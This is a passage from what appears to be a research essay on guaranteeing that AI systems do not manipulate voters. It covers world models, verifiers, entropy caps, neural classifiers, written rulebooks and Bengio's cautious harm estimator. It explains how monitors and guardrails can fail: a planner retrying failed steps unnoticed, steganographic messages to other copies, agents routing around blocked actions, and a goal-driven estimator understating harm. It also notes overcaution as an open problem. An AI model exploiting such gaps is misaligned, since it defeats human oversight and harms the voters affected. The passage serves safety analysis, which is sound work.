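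A world model also has to work in a society that AI has already changed. Before an assistant is released, modellers can only observe people who haven't used it, like the control group in an experiment. Li and Ji tested tuning a simulation on a control group, and the prompt that best reproduced the group's answers made the predicted effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. A world model fitted closely to the electorate of 2026 could likewise mispredict the electorate of 2030, when many voters may have an assistant that summarises the news for them. Modellers could retrain it as new data came in, but the guarantee has to hold before those data exist.

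### The argument from capable planners

Dalrymple and colleagues answer such doubts by arguing that an AI system could reliably carry out an elaborate social plan, such as persuading a country's officials to cancel an election, only if people were predictable enough for an adequate world model to exist. If people are less predictable than that, the plan will probably fail, and there is less to fear.

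The argument works best for a plan that the system can't adjust along the way. Suppose a plan has 30 steps and the system can predict well enough to make each one succeed 90 percent of the time. The whole plan then succeeds only 4 percent of the time (0.9³⁰). For the whole plan to succeed 90 percent of the time, each step would have to succeed more than 99.6 percent of the time. A system that managed this would show that the people involved are highly predictable.

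But a real planner can see what happened and try again. If it gets three independent attempts at each step, a step succeeds with a probability of 0.999 and the whole plan with a probability of 0.97, even though the planner's predictions are no better than before. It has to fail harmlessly and without anyone noticing, which is a real constraint, but politicians and fraudsters manage this often enough without a mathematical model of society.

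The two sides also need different knowledge. In logical terms:

planner: there is a plan for which P(success) is high

verifier: for every output that it approves, P(harm) ≤ δ

The planner can even choose the people it understands best. A fraudster who emails a million people and fools one in a thousand gets 1,000 victims without predicting who they will be. The fraudster needs only averages, which current models predict best. ARIA's specification, by contrast, protects every person.

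The gatekeeper can refuse any output it doesn't understand and approve only those whose effects are easy to bound, which makes its task much smaller if the system has a narrow job. For a general assistant, though, the gatekeeper still has to be right about every message the system might submit and every harm the specification covers, including unplanned harms.

Developers might also try to extract the planner's own model of society and give it to the verifier. That would require interpretability tools that can read the model, and the model might cover only what the plan needed. A system that had learned to predict ten ministers well enough to get an election cancelled might predict poorly how millions of voters would react.

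## What can be specified or enforced instead

Developers can restrict an AI system even if they can't define manipulation or forecast how a message will affect an electorate. They can narrow the system's choice of outputs, train a neural network to classify outputs as manipulative or not, write rules in plain English for a model to apply, or block actions whose estimated risk is too high. These methods give weaker guarantees than a proof based on a full definition would, and each lets through different kinds of misconduct.

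### Answers that leave the system no choice

A system that writes free text can choose its words to serve some purpose of its own. It could also hide a message in them for another copy of itself (steganography). Defenders of guaranteed safe AI propose preventing this by requiring two proofs with every answer, one that the answer solves the task without breaking the safety specification and one that no other answer does. The system can then only give that answer or decline, which leaves it at most one bit of choice.

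This works for tasks with exact answers, such as finding the polling station for an address, but not for requests like "explain this tax proposal to me", which have thousands of acceptable answers.

Even a single bit, such as the choice of whether to answer, can matter when a system uses it on many people. Suppose 100,000 people ask an assistant where to vote, half of whom support party A and half party B, and the assistant declines whenever a B supporter asks. If 2 percent of those 50,000 people then fail to vote, B loses 1,000 votes, even though every answer the assistant gave was the only correct one. The developer could prevent this by having a lookup table answer whenever the assistant declines, but that fallback works only for tasks that don't need an advanced AI system.

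The proofs also don't restrict the person who sets the task. A governing party could ask for the lawful district map that would win it the most seats. With a fixed rule for breaking ties, that request has one correct answer, so the system that finds it exercises no influence of its own. Only the safety specification could exclude the map, so somebody would again have to define a fair map.

Many useful tasks have several good answers, so the defenders would also accept a cap on the entropy of the system's choice. Entropy measures, in bits, how much freedom a choice leaves. A choice among k equally likely options has log₂ k bits, so an assistant that may list three candidates in any order has six options, or about 2.6 bits.

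A low cap on a system's bits of choice limits how well it can search for a harmful answer. Suppose one acceptable answer in a million would do serious damage. If a separate program draws 1,024 acceptable answers at random and the system picks one, the system has 10 bits of choice, and the chance that the list contains a damaging answer is about one in 1,000. With 20 bits, or about a million answers, the chance rises to 65 percent. A system that chooses between two acceptable options for each word of a 200-word reply has 200 bits.

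The cap should apply to the number of options, not average entropy. A system could send 999 in 1,000 voters the same standard message and choose the remaining voter's message from a million tailored versions. Its average entropy would be only about 0.03 bits per message, but with 10 million voters, it could still send each of 10,000 people the version most likely to work on them.

### Rules for the whole system

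Dalrymple and colleagues note that safety can be easier to specify for a whole system than for its parts. For example, engineers can specify that a self-driving car must not hit anyone, even if they can't define what it means for its software to classify every object correctly. With persuasion, the overall outcome is the hard part to specify, but a developer can still write simple rules for the system's behavior. It could require its assistants to disclose that they are AI, send no voter more than one political message a day, never use medical records to choose a message, and keep a public copy of everything they send. Once someone had defined "political", a program could check all of these rules from complete logs.

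Some rules of this kind apply to companies rather than to individual outputs. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers to design their systems so that people are told they are dealing with an AI. *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026), a set of tests for compliance with published rulebooks, used three language models to judge which obligations an assistant could obey or break in a single reply or action. Only 39.3 percent of the obligations in Article 50 qualified, compared with 68.0 percent of those in AI companies' own rulebooks. A verifier that checks replies one at a time would therefore miss most of the obligations in Article 50.

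Disclosure prevents a chatbot from posing as a neighbour or a nurse. It protects people much less from open persuasion, since the chatbots in the election experiments changed people's views even though participants knew they were talking to an AI.

A cap on messages can fail because permitted messages can mislead in combination. Suppose a company wants to stop its assistant from misleading voters about candidates. It limits the assistant to one political message per voter per day, and each message must be true, unemotional and labelled as machine-written. One candidate has missed 20 of 400 votes in parliament. For 20 days, the assistant tells a voter about a different vote she missed. Every message follows the rules, but by the end the voter may believe that the candidate hardly ever attends, although she attended 95 percent of the votes.

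The developer could add a rule that everything a voter receives about a candidate in a month must fairly represent the candidate's record. But someone would then have to define fair representation, which is about as hard as defining a one-sided briefing. A limit of three messages a month would be simpler and reduce the damage, but it would restrict honest campaigning just as much. Voters could also receive three messages from each of several companies unless the companies shared records of whom they had contacted, which would create a privacy risk.

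Agents may also find ways round a rule that covers only single actions. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that used software tools to carry out transactions. Even when 94 percent of their unsafe actions were blocked, the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, because they found other unsafe routes. This is one study and newer agents may do better, but the weakness is general, because blocking an action doesn't remove the goal that led the agent to try it.

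### Terms that a neural network defines

A level 4 specification keeps its overall structure in logic and uses a neural network for the term that nobody can define. Developers might train a network M on conversations that people have labelled as manipulative or harmless. M(v, h) is then true if the network classifies the course of events h as manipulating person v, and ARIA's formula becomes, without the do-nothing comparison:

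P( ∃v ∈ V : M(v, W(AI, ω)) ) < 10⁻⁴

This statement is exact, because a trained network is a fixed mathematical function. But a proof of it would be about M's classifications. To get from there to manipulation itself, an auditor needs a second term:

P(someone is manipulated) ≤ P(M flags someone) + P(someone is manipulated and M flags nobody)

The proof limits only the first term on the right. Developers have to estimate the second by testing M, which is as hard as testing any other automatic grader. A network trained on conversations in which manipulators often say "last chance" might learn to detect that phrase, and could then pass a message such as "your mother would have signed". It would also pass any manipulation that the people who labelled the training data failed to notice.

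Interpretability research might reduce this uncertainty. Researchers would have to find the network's internal representation of manipulation and show that the verdict depends on it rather than on cues that often accompany manipulation. They would also have to show that the representation responds correctly to tactics absent from the training data. For borderline cases, people would first have to agree on the correct response.

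An auditor who monitors only an internal pattern that predicts a model's verdicts could miss a change in those verdicts. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) examines language models that judge whether documents comply with a regulation. It identifies a direction in a model's internal activity, meaning a weighted combination of the numbers inside the network, that predicts whether the model will find a document compliant. It then changes the rule while keeping the document the same. In one case, replacing the rule with an unrelated one or reversing its obligations flipped the verdict, but activity along this direction moved by at most 7.9 percent of its baseline size.

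In *The Democratic Ontology Deficit*, Ceresa and Ceresa (2026) looked inside language models for concepts that a specification about democracy might need. They argue that people can understand public action only in terms of roles, responsibilities, relationships and purposes. For example, "I sentence you to ten years" sends someone to prison when a judge says it in court, but not when a stranger posts it on a forum.

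They tested three fairly small models. For the concept of role, they gave a model 100 everyday situations, such as a child falling over in a park. They told it to respond once as a "communal" person and once as an "independent" person, and found the direction along which its internal activity differed between the two. Then they gave it 35 new situations without either instruction and measured where its activity fell along that direction. A score of 0 means the activity matched the independent version, and 1 means it matched the communal one. They tested the other concepts in the same way, with "obligated" for responsibility, "accountable" for relationship and "collaborative" for purpose. For comparison, they also measured honesty using data from earlier research.

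| | Llama 2 (13B) | Mistral (7B) | Llama 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | −0.047 | 0.008 | −0.039 |
| Responsibility | 0.219 | 0.052 | −0.176 |
| Relationship | 0.810 | 0.326 | 0.801 |
| Purpose | 0.146 | 0.088 | 0.334 |
| Honesty | 0.707 | 0.728 | 0.905 |

Ceresa and Ceresa conclude that developers have trained models to be honest but have neglected the concepts that democratic life depends on. Llama 3 scored higher than Llama 2 on honesty, almost the same on role, and lower on responsibility.

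The results are weak evidence of whether a model could recognise an abuse of office. The scores show which adjective a model's default activity resembles in situations that deliberately contain no institutions. People also want judges and election officials to be independent, so "independent" isn't the opposite of "democratic". Ceresa and Ceresa acknowledge that they measured representations, not behaviour, and that larger models may differ. A better test for a learned predicate would be whether a network has an internal feature that responds whenever officials exceed their powers, however the text describes their actions.

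### Rulebooks in ordinary language

At level 2, developers write the rules in ordinary language and rely on a model to interpret them. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion. Claude must not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases, and should treat any wish to hide how it is influencing someone as a warning sign.

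The constitution also tells Claude not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people gained the power by a fair process, whether they remain accountable, and whether they act openly. The constitution forbids Claude outright from helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, but this ban is meant for flagrant cases, and Claude has to use its judgement in less clear ones.

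The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec allow general political persuasion but forbid content designed to manipulate the political views of particular individuals or groups. In the late 2025 version, OpenAI also promises not to let people use its models to erode participation in civic processes. That promise is about the company's conduct, so nobody could check it from a single reply.

Rules like these cover far more than anyone has managed to formalise. If a ministry says it wants tender rules that will take advertising away from a critical newspaper, a model can recognise the problem without a definition of press freedom. But if the ministry asks for ordinary tender rules without stating its purpose, the model will probably help. There is no proven limit on how often this happens, so the only evidence of compliance comes from tests.

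Rhodes and Singer tested eight models on 397 rules from company rulebooks, laws and other documents. They wrote four prompts for each rule, including a borderline case and an attempt to pressure the model into breaking it, and another model judged the replies. GPT-4o failed 70.7 percent of the strictest rules that applied to it in OpenAI's Model Spec. Two Claude models failed 0.0 and 9.1 percent of the strictest rules in Anthropic's constitution.

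These figures don't show which company's current models follow rules better, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and one rulebook is harder to follow than the other. After adjusting for difficulty, Rhodes and Singer found no clear evidence that models do better on their own company's rulebook. They also excluded 88 rules, almost all from the company rulebooks, because testing them would have meant asking for prohibited content.

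Scores also depended on the judge. When Rhodes and Singer had two other models judge the same replies, one model's overall score varied by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. An auditor could therefore use the test to compare how well two models follow a rulebook, but not to certify that a model scores at least 0.95.

More detailed rules can make judgements more consistent. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports that detailed written definitions, combined with panels of models, reduced disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57. The models also followed the definitions more faithfully than human annotators. Most remaining disagreements came from ambiguous cases in which several provisions applied and the document didn't specify what to assume about the user's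 intentions. Political requests are often ambiguous in this way. Someone who asks for a letter that will worry pensioners about a pension cut may be trying to inform them or to frighten them.

Consistency also doesn't prove that models are applying the rule. If every model on a panel classifies one-sided briefings as harmless, the models will agree and approve them all. As a partial check, *Verdict Without the Rule* suggests deleting or reversing the rule to see whether the verdict changes. If it doesn't, the model has based its verdict on something else, such as patterns from its training.

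*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) asks models to state their own safety rules and compares those rules with their behavior. If a model states a rule as absolute, it should refuse even harmless requests on the subject, so one helpful reply shows that the rule has exceptions in practice. By this standard, a model with an absolute rule against writing political manipulation would have to refuse to help a novelist with a scene about a dishonest candidate. Most developers would want an exception for the novelist, but people who plan to manipulate voters could then claim to be writing novels.

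### A cautious estimate of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes blocking an action if a cautious estimate of its probability of causing harm is too high. Developers can state a rule in ordinary language and include uncertainty about its meaning in the estimate, so they don't have to settle on one definition of harm.

The paper explains the idea with a committee of wise people who hold different theories of the world. All the theories fit the data equally well, and one of them is correct, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' predictions, the others can outvote the one who is right about a danger. If it uses the highest prediction of harm instead, its estimate can't be lower than the correct member's. In practice, some theories are more plausible than others, so the method ignores the least plausible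 ones.

To do this, the estimator ranks theories by their probability given the data. It keeps a theory if that theory has at least a share α (alpha) of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The cautious estimate is the highest probability of harm under any theory that it keeps. Here is an invented example with three theories about a political message:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Probability that the message manipulates the reader, if the theory is true |
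|---|---|---|
| The reader weighs the arguments | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| The length of the message impresses the reader | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| The message sets off a fear that the reader can't put aside | 0.05 | 0.40 |

The weighted average is 0.023. If α is 0.1, the estimator drops the third theory, because its weight of 0.05 is less than a tenth of the total, and the cautious estimate is 0.01. If α is 0.04, it keeps the third theory, and the estimate rises to 0.40. A gatekeeper with a limit of 0.02 would pass the message when α is 0.1 and block it when α is 0.04.

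The paper proves that a small enough α gives a guarantee. If

α < δ × (the prior probability of the true theory)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the cautious estimate never falls below the true probability of harm, however long the system runs. The prior probability is the one the true theory had before the estimator saw any data. If it was 0.01 and developers want δ to be one in ten thousand, α must be below one in a million. The estimator must then keep every theory with at least a millionth of the total probability, and any of these theories can block an action.

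Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that repeatedly chose among ten options. Its rewards depended on which of 1,024 theories was true, and a reward above a threshold caused an explosion. With a very low α, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories.

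Overcaution would probably be worse for political messages, because almost any emotional appeal is manipulative under some plausible reading of "manipulate". Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, along with how to efficiently estimate the probabilities and search for the most cautious theory.

The simulation's list of theories also included the true one, which no one can guarantee for theories about people. If the true theory has a prior probability of zero, no α satisfies the condition. For example, if a chatbot discovers a way of exploiting lonely people that none of the estimator's theories allows for, every theory may rate its messages as safe.

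Data can even favour the wrong theory. Suppose that under one theory, "harm" means that a person was manipulated, and under another, it means that the records show manipulation. While the records are accurate, both theories predict the data equally well. Once a case of covert manipulation goes unrecorded, the second theory predicts the data better, and the estimator gives it more weight. If α is small enough, the estimator will probably keep both theories until the first unrecorded case. Until then, it could block an action that would corrupt the records, provided the first theory counts that action as harm. But covert manipulation often goes unrecorded even when no one tampers with the records, because the victims don't notice it.

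### Scientist AI

The estimator could be dangerous if it had goals, because it might understate the probability of a harm it wanted to cause. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and others, proposes a system called Scientist AI that makes predictions but has no goals of its own. It could serve as a guardrail that calculates the probability of various harms from an agent's proposed action and allows or blocks the action accordingly.

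*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train such a predictor. The training data distinguish facts from claims. If a minister says that crime has doubled, the data record that the minister said so, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether crime has doubled. Training also never rewards the predictor for the effects of its predictions, so it does not directly encourage the predictor to steer events.

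The guardrail withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount compared with withholding it. The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm.

Small permitted increases can add up, as with the messages about missed votes. If p is 1 percent, adding 0.05 to its log-odds raises it only to about 1.05 percent. If 100 releases each add 0.05, p reaches 60 percent. The 2026 paper therefore treats the safety of a series of releases as a separate condition that developers must check or assume. It suggests dividing a total risk budget among the releases but leaves the details to future work.

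LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced the paper as a formal safety case, meaning a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Its main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

The paper groups randomly initialised predictors by how well they do on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. For example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

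The paper argues that R should be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In its example, a mental-health chatbot gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical moments each. The guardrail would have to make a mistake at all 10,000 moments. If 1 percent of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper uses this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. It also says that neither C nor R can be calculated directly in practice.

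A predictor's errors about manipulation could easily be correlated. If the training data contain little evidence that flattery harms people, an honest predictor might underestimate that risk at all 10,000 moments for the same reason. The theorem wouldn't count this predictor as dangerous, because it defines danger by the best estimate the data support, not by what really happens. Bengio and colleagues say that their results don't settle whether the data are good enough to reveal the relevant hazards.

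They also exclude deliberate misuse. A government could ask an honest predictor which lawful measures would most likely keep it in office, and the guardrail would withhold the answer only if the developers' definition of harm covered such a case. One of the paper's examples of a harmful event is a single actor gaining economic, computational or political resources beyond a specified threshold. Somebody has to set that threshold, and a party that wins a fair election by a landslide also gains a great deal of political power.

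Self-fulfilling forecasts raise a similar problem. If any of several forecasts would come true once published, the paper proposes that developers choose among them by explicit, audited criteria, such as the lowest predicted probability of harm. In an election where a candidate would get 40 percent of the vote if the forecast were 40 and 60 percent if it were 60, the developers' definition of harm could decide who wins.
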